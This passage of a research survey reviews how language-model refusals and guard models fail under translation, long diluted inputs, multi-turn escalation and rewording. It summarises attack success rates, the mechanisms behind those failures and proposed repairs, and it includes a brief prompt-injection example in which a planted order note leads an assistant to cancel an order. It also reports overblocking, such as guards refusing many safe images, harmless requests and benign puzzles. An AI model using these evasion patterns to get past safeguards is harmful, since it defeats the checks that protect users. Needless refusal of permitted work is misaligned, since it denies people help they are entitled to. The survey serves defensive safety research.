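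The English direction restored refusals almost completely in Belarusian but only partly in Bashkir and Tajik. The directions Ivanova extracted from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect on any language, including their own. The model also separated harmful from harmless requests less well in these two languages than in Belarusian. However, some of the answers that complied gave no dangerous help, and in Belarusian the attack success rate was only 16%, well below the compliance rate.

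A refusal direction found in text also has some effect on images. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) strengthened this direction in three models that accept images, and in most layers the models then refused unsafe images more often than safe ones. But image inputs pushed activations towards refusal even when the images were safe, and at one layer of Gemma 3 the intervention made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images. D'Incà and colleagues then subtracted the average activation for randomly coloured images, which have no meaning, and this separated the activations for safe and unsafe images much better.

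### Observations that would favour each view

Both arguments can be partly right, because a model may have a single mechanism for refusing and still fail to recognise harm in forms that its refusal training didn't cover. But they lead to different predictions about repairs.

| Experiment | Result that favours mismatched generalization | Result that favours a shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Train refusals on some kinds of input and test on others | Refusals improve only on the trained kinds | Refusals improve about as much on the others |
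| Strengthen the refusal direction where refusals fail | Little changes | Refusals return |
| Enlarge the model but keep refusal training the same | The gap between kinds of input stays or grows | The gap shrinks as the model represents different kinds more alike |

Results from the first experiment lean towards the shared mechanism. *Who Bridges Safety?* strengthened the shared pathways, which improved refusals in languages left out of its training. *One Anchor for All* (2026) trained only on English safety data, changed only the parts of the model that languages and media share, and found gains in unseen languages and with images. *ACTR* (2026) reports gains in four languages absent from its training: Swahili, Javanese, Bulgarian and Vietnamese. Before that training, however, its models had a different fault, in that they recognised a risk while reasoning in English but then gave an unsafe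 answer in the user's language.

These three papers propose training methods meant to make safety spread, and the first two target the shared parts. They show that safety can carry over, but ordinary refusal training may not achieve this. Ivanova's results are relevant to the second experiment but mixed, since the English direction removed only about half of the compliance in Bashkir and Tajik.

Finished models give less decisive evidence. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to none of 75 harmful requests in English and to 35 of 375 in five other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) compared several larger models across 60 languages. Translation raised the attack success rate of Olmo 3.1 32B from 0% to 13.7%, as mismatched generalization predicts. The rate for Qwen3.5 27B stayed below 1%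 with or without translation. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was higher on the English originals (13.0%) than on the translations (5.3%), which neither view predicts. The Qwen result would fit either view if the developer had included many languages in refusal training, but otherwise it looks like evidence of carry-over.

These tests also need harmless requests in each kind of input. Without them, a model that refuses everything in Welsh, or cannot read it, would look as though its safety had carried over. In Neuwinger and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS 20B had an attack success rate of only 0.4% on translated requests, but it refused 31.8% of comparable harmless ones. Qwen3.5 refused 3.5% of the harmless requests, so blanket refusal does not explain its low attack success rate on translated requests. These refusal rates may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels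 they checked.

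## Experiments on length and conversation turns

Length is one of the easier differences to test on its own, because a tester can lengthen a text without changing its language or the harmful request in it. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that very long prompts could weaken the refusals of main models, a technique they called many-shot jailbreaking. In *LongGuard* (2026), Chen, Wu and Hu found that most of the guard models they tested get much worse as the text grows.

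### A harmful passage in a longer text

Chen and colleagues took short harmful and harmless passages from 17 existing safety test sets and surrounded each with harmless Wikipedia text, producing texts of 256 to 32,768 words. Each guard model had to give the long text the label that the passage alone deserved. The test used 30,400 of these texts and 13 guard models. Two of the models have both a strict and a loose setting, which made 15 configurations in total.

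Mean unsafe recall fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768 words, with the two adjustable guards at their strict setting. Recall on safe texts (the share correctly labeled safe) hardly changed, rising by an average of 1.3 percentage points across all 15 configurations. Results differed greatly between guards.

| Guard model | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | False-positive rate, 256 words | 32,768 words |
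|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% |

At 256 words, WildGuard caught slightly more than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, so a developer who compared them only on short texts would have picked WildGuard, which misses almost everything in a long document. Size does not explain the differences well either. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is the largest guard tested, with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but PolyGuard, with 7 billion, held up far better than Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion.

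Recall on safe texts can stay steady even when a guard misses many harmful ones. ShieldGemma labelled every text of 32,768 words safe, so it made no mistakes on the harmless texts and caught none of the harmful ones. Several other guards shifted in the same direction, raising fewer false alarms but missing many more harmful texts.

At the longest length, about 40% of WildGuard's answers also couldn't be read by a program as a verdict, and Chen and colleagues counted these as wrong. A developer could treat unreadable answers as alarms, but this would block many harmless texts too, which is why WildGuard's false-positive rate in the table is so high.

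Recall often began to fall at lengths well short of the longest tested. Llama Guard 3 detected 66.1% of harmful passages at 256 words but only 37.7% at 1,024 words, about two printed pages.

### Dilution

Adding harmless text makes the input longer and also makes the harmful passage a smaller share of it, an effect Chen and colleagues call dilution. To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, they ran a control in which copies of the harmful passage filled the whole text. Recall in the control fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, a loss of 17.9 points, compared with 50.9 points when harmless text filled the space. By simple subtraction, dilution accounts for about two thirds of the 50.9-point loss.

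That split is approximate because repetition gives a guard many chances to detect the passage, which may partly offset the effect of length. In the control, the guards still caught an average of two thirds of the harmful texts at 32,768 words, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that they cannot process long texts at all.

Averaged across the guards, recall was slightly higher, by 1.7 to 4.5 points, when the filler was on a subject related to the passage. Recall also depended on where the passage appeared in the text, so a test that always uses the same position can give a misleading result.

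### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues then looked inside six of the guards to see how dilution produces a wrong verdict. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads, small components that fetch information from other parts of the text, each spread a fixed total of attention over the tokens they can see. If a head gives token *j* a relevance score *s*ⱼ, the token's share of attention is

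exp(*s*ⱼ/*τ*) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ/*τ*),

where the sum runs over all the tokens, and *τ*, called the temperature, is normally 1.

To see why filler matters, suppose the relevant token has an attention score of 2 and every filler token has a score of 0. With ten filler tokens, the relevant token gets 42% of the attention. With 1,000, it gets 0.7%, even though it still gets far more than any single filler token.

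The effect was smaller in the real guards but in the same direction. Chen and colleagues measured the share of attention from the last token before the verdict that went to the harmful passage. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, this share fell to between a third and a fifth of its starting value. It rose in the control with repeated passages.

Before answering, a guard computes one score for "unsafe" and another for "safe", and the higher score decides the verdict. As attention to the harmful passage fell, the lead of "unsafe" over "safe" shrank in all six guards. In several, the "safe" score was often higher, so those guards labelled harmful texts safe. The lead showed no general decline in the control.

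Attention, scores and recall moved together even after Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.83. Correlations cannot show that one causes the next, so they also intervened directly, on texts of roughly 8,000 words or more:

- When they hid everything except the harmful passage, recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%.
- When they showed the guards an equal amount of filler instead, the guards still flagged 24.0% of the texts. Some of the original 47.8% were therefore probably alarms that had little to do with the harmful passage.
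- When they multiplied attention to the passage by eight in the 5% of heads most focused on such passages, recall rose by 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

The last result supports a causal role for attention, but 6.4 points is a small part of the recall lost to dilution. The intervention could not have restored all of it, because the chosen heads are only some of those that carry information about the passage.

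### Two repairs and their costs

The simpler fix, chunked detection, splits a long text into pieces of 64 to 512 words and has the guard judge each one separately. If the guard flags any piece, the system flags the whole text. Splitting the text helps because guards work well when a harmful passage makes up a large share of what they judge.

The other repair, attention-head sharpening, lowers the temperature *τ* in the heads that focus most on harmful passages. In the invented example with 1,000 filler tokens, halving *τ* raises the relevant token's share from 0.7% to about 5%. The method works without locating the harmful passage, but it requires access to the guard's inner workings, so developers cannot use it on a guard they can only reach over the internet. Neither repair requires further training.

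In both cases, the guard first judges the text as usual, and the repair applies only if the verdict is "safe". Chen and colleagues used one part of their data to choose the settings by length, separately for prompts and replies, and another part to measure the results.

| Mean of six guards | No repair | Chunked detection | Attention-head sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
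| False-positive rate | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Processing at 256 words | 1 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| Processing at 32,768 words | 1 | 2.9 times | 1.8 times |

Chunking helped most on the longest texts, where it raised the F1 score from 40.2 to 79.4. Both repairs also worked on four other sets of long texts that had not been used to choose the settings. Averaged over all five sets, chunking raised scores by 21.8 points and sharpening by 12.6. The weakest guards gained most. Nemotron Guard V3 gained 40 points from chunking, while PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust, gained nothing.

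False positives rise because each additional piece can set off a false alarm. If each harmless piece had an independent 1% chance of doing so, a text of 128 pieces would set off at least one about 72% of the time. The measured rate was lower, at 45.4%, for texts of 32,768 words split into 128 pieces of 256 words. With pieces of 64 words, it rose to 75.5%.

These false alarms matter more in practice than the F1 scores suggest, because more than half of the texts in the test were harmful. If only 100 of 10,000 long texts were harmful, the guards would wrongly block about 1,700 harmless texts without a repair and about 2,900 with chunking, at the rates in the table. Chunking would therefore block about 1,200 more harmless texts to catch at most 100 harmful ones. It seems better suited to selecting texts for closer review than to blocking them outright.

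Chunking can find a harmful passage that fits inside one piece, but its design also prevents it from finding harm that exists only when several pieces are read together.

### Risk that builds up over a conversation

A guard that scores each message separately has the same limit, so it would miss the pupil who gets an equation solved one sum at a time. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this conversational risk accumulation, which they define as a case where each message scores below the alarm threshold on its own but a score that includes the earlier messages rises above it. Besides splitting up a request, a user may change the subject gradually, wear down a model's refusals, or collect facts about a person that are sensitive only in combination.

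Mishra and colleagues built a stateful guard, meaning one that keeps a record of the conversation and updates it after each turn. It follows three signals:

- Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening purpose. A small model turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and drift is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists.
- Accumulated information measures how much the model has revealed about each person, organisation or place, with more weight for more sensitive facts. The score grows faster than the number of facts. If the guard tracks four equally sensitive facts about one person, revealing two gives a score of 0.125, three gives 0.42 and all four give 1.
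- Compliance measures whether the model has been refusing less often over the last few turns.

The test set for the guard contained 1,200 artificial conversations, half of them harmful. Each harmful kind had harmless counterparts on similar topics, and every conversation had eight user turns, so a guard could not succeed by counting turns. The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

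A weighted sum of the three signals did little better than chance. It did worst on conversations that collected facts about a person, partly because the harmless versions were about historical figures such as Marie Curie, while the harmful versions were about fictional people. The harmless versions therefore mentioned more real names and places and scored higher.

Mishra and colleagues then trained a small network to combine the signals with a few other features, such as the length of each reply. It carries a summary of the conversation forward,

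*h*ₜ = *F*(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁),

where *x*ₜ describes the current turn and *h*ₜ₋₁ is the summary of all the earlier ones. They also trained a variant to ignore which family of attack a conversation came from, in the hope that it would learn something more general.

| Test (AUROC) | Weighted sum | Network | Variant that ignores attack family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 0.598 | 0.993 | 0.919 |
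| Reworded conversations | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| Attack families absent from training (mean of five) | not tested | 0.628 | 0.647 |
| Attacks written by people | 0.063 | 0.919 | 0.929 |

The drop after rewording shows that the first network had partly memorised the phrases used to generate the conversations. The variant still performed well after rewording, but neither version did well on new attack families. For one of the five families, both versions ranked harmless conversations above harmful ones more than half the time, even after training on the other four.

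The results on attacks written by people look better, but they measure only how well the network ranks conversations. A working guard also needs a threshold. With the one carried over from the artificial conversations, the network caught only 20.7% of these attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. The variant was very sensitive to its threshold. According to the paper, raising it from 0.476 to 0.492 cut false alarms on ordinary chats from 100% to none and increased the share of attacks caught from 90% to 100%. That increase cannot be right, since raising a threshold can never catch more attacks, and the false-alarm figures in the paper's text and tables are inconsistent elsewhere too. The paper's claim that the guard is ready for use therefore needs an independent check.

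Mishra and colleagues also gave two ordinary guard models the whole conversation at once. On the attacks written by people, the smallest Qwen3Guard reached an AUROC of 0.997, better than the stateful guard, while a small Llama Guard 3 reached only 0.695. Showing a good guard the full transcript may therefore be enough for short conversations. But these conversations had only three user turns, and dilution will probably make this approach less accurate as transcripts grow. A stateful guard could then have an advantage, though nobody has shown this. Mishra and colleagues' stateful guard also slows down in longer conversations because it recalculates its signals over the whole history. It took 73 milliseconds per turn in eight-turn conversations and 1.7 seconds per turn in 128-turn conversations.

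### A dataset in which counting turns was enough

Mishra and colleagues also warn about test data. CoSafe, a public collection of conversations, is a common source of multi-turn attacks. In the version they used, all 750 conversations with gradual attacks had three user turns and all 1,050 others had one, so a program could separate the two groups perfectly just by counting turns.

The weighted sum scored 0.9999 on this dataset. When Mishra and colleagues compared the same attacks with ordinary chats that also had three user turns, its score fell to 0.083, which is far worse than chance and means it ranked the conversations almost exactly backwards. The drift signal had been responding to changes of subject, which are more common in ordinary chats than in attacks.

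Dataset labels can also mislead. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), which describes another detector that scores whole conversations, notes that some datasets label every attempted jailbreak, while others label only successful ones. A detector trained on the second kind may learn to recognise harmful replies, which is less useful for stopping an attack before the model answers.

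### Single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same models

Attacks over several turns often have a higher success rate than single-message attacks, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how a study measures it. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The work comes from Cisco, which sells AI security products. Single-message attacks succeeded 13.1% of the time on average, and multi-turn attacks 64.2%.

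The two figures differ in more than the number of turns. The single messages came from a fixed collection of 1,024 prompts, while in the conversations another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote each message in response to the previous reply and judged whether the attack had succeeded. Conversations averaged five to ten turns, so the attacker had several attempts. If each turn were an independent attempt with a 13.1% chance of success, the attack would succeed about 50% of the time within five turns and about 75% within ten. Real turns are not independent, but the calculation shows that extra attempts alone could produce a gap of this size. *MT-JailBench* (2026) gives the same general warning about comparing multi-turn attacks.

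However, extra attempts cannot explain the differences between models. Attacks on Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 1B succeeded at similar rates with single messages, 16.7% and 15.3%, but in conversations the rates were 87.0% and 25.9%. Chang and colleagues credit Google's emphasis on safety for Gemma's result. Another possible reason is that Gemma, by far the smallest model tested, was less able to produce what the attacker wanted.

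In a follow-up, *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models, many since replaced by newer versions. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all 15.

| Model | Single-turn attack success rate | Multi-turn attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
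| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |

Single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 points for eight models. Five did worse in conversations, and three, all from Amazon's Nova family, did better. Switching on reasoning, which lets Grok work through a problem before it replies, roughly halved its multi-turn rate. Gemini 3 Pro ranked well ahead of Nova Lite on single-turn results but behind it on multi-turn results.

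The follow-up again used different prompts for its single-turn and multi-turn tests, and deliberately included some single prompts with high success rates. It also counted attacks rather than conversations, averaging nearly five attacks per conversation, so its multi-turn rates are not comparable with those of the earlier study. Both studies tested models without the filters that a finished product may have.

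*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) made a cleaner comparison by putting the same requests to the same models in both single-turn and multi-turn form. On average, attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in a single turn and 24.1% over several turns. The two forms often succeeded on different requests, so a single-turn test alone would have missed some weaknesses. The small average gap suggests that much of the larger gap in other studies may come from the attacker's freedom to adapt and try again, although the models in this comparison are old.

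The average can also depend on a few similar attacks. In *APort Vault* (2026), a test of agents that authorise payments, extra turns raised one family of attacks from 1 success in 2,184 attempts to 112 in 2,183, but made little difference to the others. Defences can be uneven too. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that one defence worked well against single-turn attacks but much less well against multi-turn ones.

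None of these comparisons isolates the effect of where a request appears in a conversation. That would require sending the same request as an opening message and again after many harmless exchanges, with the same number of attempts each time. An attacker who adapts over ten turns also adjusts their messages to the model's replies, so a high success rate for multi-turn attacks does not by itself show that models refuse less often as a conversation gets longer.

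### What synthetic texts leave out

Chen and colleagues' long texts test how well a guard finds a harmful passage in unrelated material. In a real conversation, the earlier turns often determine what a message means. Whether "Do the next step" is harmful, for example, can depend on the steps that came before. LongGuard gives each long text the label of its short passage, so it cannot test whether a guard understands such messages.

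Chen and colleagues repeated the test with real chats around the harmful passages, and mean unsafe recall for six guards fell from 68.7% to 27.3%. Dilution is therefore not limited to encyclopedia articles. But the chats were unrelated to the harmful passages, and nobody in them was responding to the model's refusals.

The artificial texts could understate or overstate how well guards perform in use. Real users may return to a harmful subject many times, and the control with repeated passages suggests that guards perform better in that case. On the other hand, Chen and colleagues removed any piece of Wikipedia text that one of their filtering guards had flagged. This kept the labels accurate, but it also removed the harmless passages most likely to cause false alarms. Chunking may therefore block more harmless text in practice than in the main test.

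An attack that a guard misses can still fail, because the main model may refuse it. LongGuard did not test main models, whose refusals may change over a long conversation for reasons unrelated to the guard. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and some developers run their own multi-turn tests.

Recorded conversations would be better evidence, but suitable ones are hard to find. Mishra and colleagues searched 200,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and found only 59 in which harm appeared to escalate, too few for a reliable test. They relied on moderation labels, so they may have missed conversations in which every message looks harmless.

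## Experiments on language, wording and encoding

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that harmful requests could get past GPT-4's safeguards when translated into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Deng and colleagues found that year that models were more likely to give harmful answers in such languages, according to *SomaliBench Eval* (2026). The gap is still wide in some small open models, but several commercial models now fail most often in English.

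### Refusals in rarer languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three small open models from 2024 in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten most common languages, 78.9% in the middle seven and 43.9% in the six rarest, which included Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. The drop varied a lot between models. Gemma 2 9B still refused 70.3% in the rarest group, while Qwen2.5 7B refused 28.8%.

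*LSR* (2026) reports a similar fall in refusal rates, from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. Some of the measured gap may come from the program used to classify answers as refusals. *AfriGuard* (2026) first found low refusal rates for harmful requests in most of ten African languages, but then found higher rates using its own evaluator, which can process longer texts without cutting them off.

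Wang and colleagues attributed the language gap to models being worse at recognising harm outside English, but Aziz and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete. They computed a harmfulness direction from activations in the ten common languages, then scored each request by how far its activations lay along that direction. The scores separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare languages too, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of them. But harmful requests in those languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the level at which the models refuse.

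Suppose a model refuses a request whenever its score is above 5. In English, harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 2. In Khmer, harmful requests score about 4 and harmless ones about 0. The scores separate harmful from harmless requests equally well in both languages, but the model refuses nothing in Khmer.

When Aziz and colleagues artificially raised the score inside the model, many refusals returned, and rarer languages needed a larger increase. The models still answered some requests, so a shifted score cannot be the whole explanation. The finding fits mismatched generalization, since the models' ability to recognize harm had extended to more languages than their refusals had.

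### Separating the model, the request and the language

An attack success rate of 20% in Javanese could mean that the model is unsafe in general, that the requests are hard to handle safely in any language, or that the model is less safe specifically in Javanese. To distinguish these causes, Zhang and colleagues adapted item response theory, which examiners use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They treated each model as a pupil, each harmful request as a question, and each safe response as a correct answer.

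They put 315 requests in ten languages to 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. Most of the models had several settings for how random their answers were, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times, for about 1.9 million answers in total, and another model judged whether each answer was safe. The probability of a safe answer is

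P(safe) = σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)]),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The other symbols are:

- *θ*, the model's general safety, and *δ*, how far its safety in this language departs from that;
- *β*, how hard the request is to answer safely in English;
- *γ*, the difficulty that the language adds to every request;
- *τ*, any further difficulty that this particular request has in this language;
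- *α*, how sharply the request distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

If *α* is 1 and the model's safety exceeds the difficulty by 2, the chance of a safe answer is 88%. A translation that adds 1 to the difficulty lowers that chance to 73%.

The request-specific term *τ* helped reveal faults in the test itself. The requests with the most extreme values included six severe mistranslations, one of which turned a question about stealing a car into one about warming it. Native speakers who checked the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions found noticeable faults or worse in 11% of them. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, so bad translations probably account for little beyond some of the outliers. The largest request-specific gaps involved physical crimes such as theft more often than abstract harms such as discrimination, and they were more common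 in Javanese and Swahili than in the other languages.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether safety is one ability or several. They compared the strongest factor behind the models' answers with the second strongest. Researchers usually treat a test as measuring one ability if this ratio is above 3. It was 7.37 on these requests but only 3.31 on XSafety, a second collection, so the evidence there is borderline. A single safety score therefore predicts fairly well which types of harm a model will refuse. The result is weaker evidence for a single mechanism inside each model, because a developer who trains thoroughly against one type of harm probably trains against the others too, which would produce the same pattern.

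One-dimensional results can also differ between languages. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the 2023 work would suggest. But 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration. Across the Grok configurations, attacks succeeded 22.0% of the time in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the question doesn't explain the lower rates in the other languages, because only about 2% of the Grok answers that Zhang and colleagues checked showed any sign of it.

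The count of 22 overstates the number of separate models, since all 16 Grok configurations come from four models. With one configuration per model, 6 of 16 did worst in English. On XSafety the total was again 22, out of 53, but it included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. Which models do worst in English therefore depends partly on the test. Nobody has explained why some models do worst in English. Neuwinger and colleagues saw the same result in Llama 3.3 70B.

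A developer therefore cannot assume that safeguards are weakest in the rarest language. Results pooled across languages make it hard to tell where they are weakest. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives one overall rate for harmful requests in seven languages, none of which belongs to the rarest group in Aziz and colleagues' study.

### Translating only the user's request

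Guard models also perform unevenly across languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around African languages, found that every family of guards scored highest in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes such gaps to training that never covered the boundary between safe and unsafe in the other languages.

Those tests changed the language of the material being judged. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, instead changed only the language of the user's request and asked guards to judge an agent's action. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant to cancel an order, and the assistant proposes a call to the cancellation tool. A guard reads the request, the record of the assistant's earlier actions and the proposed call, then allows or blocks the call. Its verdict should be the same whether the customer wrote in English or Turkish.

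The LinguaGuardBench test uses 1,220 steps from records of agents working in banking, travel, workplace chat and office software. Existing labels mark 868 steps as safe and 352 as unsafe. The steps come from only 58 different requests, which a model translated into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. File names, dates, amounts, tool calls, tool results and labels all stayed the same. If a guard's verdict changes between languages, the cause must therefore be the translation of the request or randomness in the guard.

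Two kinds of control help tell these apart. The first is a set of six English rewordings, which show how much phrasing matters: one with typing errors, four written by a model in different styles, and one paraphrased by a person. The second is a placebo version that changes only a few spaces.

The *flip rate* is the share of verdicts that differ from the guard's own verdict on the same step with the original request. Some guards are unstable even without a real change. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spaces changed. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore subtract each guard's placebo flip rate:

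adjusted flip rate = flip rate with the new request − flip rate with the placebo.

TS-Guard, a guard built for agents, changed 9.3% of its verdicts on Turkish requests and 4.5% on the placebo, so its adjusted flip rate is 4.8 percentage points.

The 19 guards tested included general models instructed to act as guards. The adjusted flip rate was higher for rarer languages, at least among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

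| Mean adjusted flip rate (points) | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Four guards built for agents | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| All nine | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The guards built specifically for this task were the least stable, possibly because their documented training data, instructions and benchmarks are in English. The averages depend heavily on a few guards. ShieldAgent, AgentDoG and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B had adjusted rates of about 7 to 10 points on Amharic, while the other six averaged about 2.6.

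With only five languages, it is also hard to tell what makes a language difficult. Amharic was the only one not written in the Latin alphabet, so its script may matter as much as its rarity. Nobody on the team reads Amharic or Swahili, so they used two other models to check those translations, and repaired four of the Amharic ones.

### Missed attacks and needless blocks

A flip can correct a mistake as well as cause one. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts on Swahili, the highest rate for any translation, but its false-positive rate fell by 5.3 points from a very high 44%, and its recall hardly moved. Changes in the two error rates are therefore more informative than flips alone. These are the results for Amharic, in percentage points, for seven of the guards:

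| Guard | Parameters | Unsafe recall in English | False-positive rate in English | Change in recall | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 4 billion | 77.3% | 29.8% | +1.7 | +1.3 |
| TS-Guard | 7.6 billion | 89.2% | 7.1% | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 9 billion | 54.0% | 17.2% | −7.4 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 100% | 30.3% | 0.0 | +2.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 100% | 35.0% | 0.0 | +0.2 |
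| Nemotron 3.5 | 30 billion | 97.7% | 33.8% | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not given | 97.7% | 1.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In all five languages, translation caused statistically significant losses of recall only in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nemotron Nano 9B lost recall in every language. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more safe steps, which inconveniences users who don't write in English but doesn't give attackers a new way past the guard. Size is only a rough guide, since TS-Guard blocked more safe steps in three languages and Qwen 3.8 27B barely changed.

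The guards' performance in English may also matter. Most of the mid-sized guards already blocked about a third of safe steps in English, so they may have had a wide margin before missing unsafe ones. Nemotron Nano 9B had no such margin because it already missed nearly half of the unsafe steps.

Results for some requests changed far more than the average of a few points. When one request for a hotel recommendation appeared in Turkish, TS-Guard blocked 92% of its 26 steps, up from 12%. When a different request appeared in Swahili, the share of steps it blocked fell from 92% to 33%. Long requests that list several tasks were often among the worst affected. All the results come from 58 requests, so a few unusual ones can shift an average, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger warn that their margins of error are probably too narrow.

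Demirkiran and Ernstberger had expected most flips to occur where the agent's notes did not repeat the request, because the guard would then depend on the translated version. This was true of most guards that overblocked. But among the guards that lost recall, and in Claude Sonnet 5, flips were more common where the notes repeated the request in English. The mismatch between a translated request and English notes may change the verdict, while without such notes, an unfamiliar language may itself push some guards towards blocking. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results and have not tested it separately.

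### A stable guard that ignores the request

The results for the three frontier models in the test, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2, changed by about one point at most. That is reassuring for German, French and Turkish, the only languages in which all three were tested. Of the three, only Gemini 3.8 Flash also judged the Swahili and Amharic versions.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate guard in the study, and no translation changed more than one of its 3,660 verdicts (three runs of 1,220 steps). Demirkiran and Ernstberger also ran this guard without the user's request, and every verdict matched the one it gave with the original English request. It could evidently judge these steps from the agent's record alone, which may be why translating the request had almost no effect.

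Ignoring the customer's request protects the guard from one weakness but may expose it to another. Suppose the shop's assistant proposes a call to cancel an order. The call is fine if the customer asked for it, but it is the result of a prompt injection if it came from a note somebody planted in the order. A guard that ignores the request has to rely on the assistant's own account of what the customer wanted, and the planted note may have influenced that account.

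LinguaGuardBench cannot measure how often this would matter. In about 60% of the steps, the agent's record contains most of the important words of the request, so a strong guard gains little from seeing the request itself. A better test would include pairs of steps with identical records but different requests, so that only the request determines whether the action is safe.

### Rewording in the same language

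English rewordings had much less effect than translation in LinguaGuardBench. Averaged over the six versions, no general model had an adjusted flip rate above 1.4 points. ShieldAgent's was 3.5 points, compared with 7.7 for translation. A polite, wordy version still changed some error rates, lowering the false-positive rate of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B by 4.8 points and raising that of Qwen 3.5 9B by 3.0.

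Wording seems to matter much more when a guard judges the reworded text itself. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) paraphrased texts without changing their meaning and counted how often six guards changed their label. Fewer than 1% of the texts that a guard had confidently rated safe flipped, compared with 36% to 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the guard. Harmful text could pass after ordinary rephrasing. These guards are older and smaller than many in LinguaGuardBench, so the difference between the two studies may reflect the models as well as the task.

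The form of a question can also trigger needless blocks. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden in stories, reports that a content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts to give Claude Fable 5.1 the puzzles. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles in the benchmark's formal version but accepted some of the puzzles written in prose. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same developer, did not have this problem. *EnigmaForge* points out that a ranking that counts refusals as wrong answers partly measures how strict each model's filters are.

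### Unusual characters

Some guards let harmful text through when it is encoded or contains unusual characters, even though the main model can read it. The guard may be unable to read the text, or it may represent the harmful meaning in its internal activations but still label the text "safe". In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for the second failure in two older open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard.

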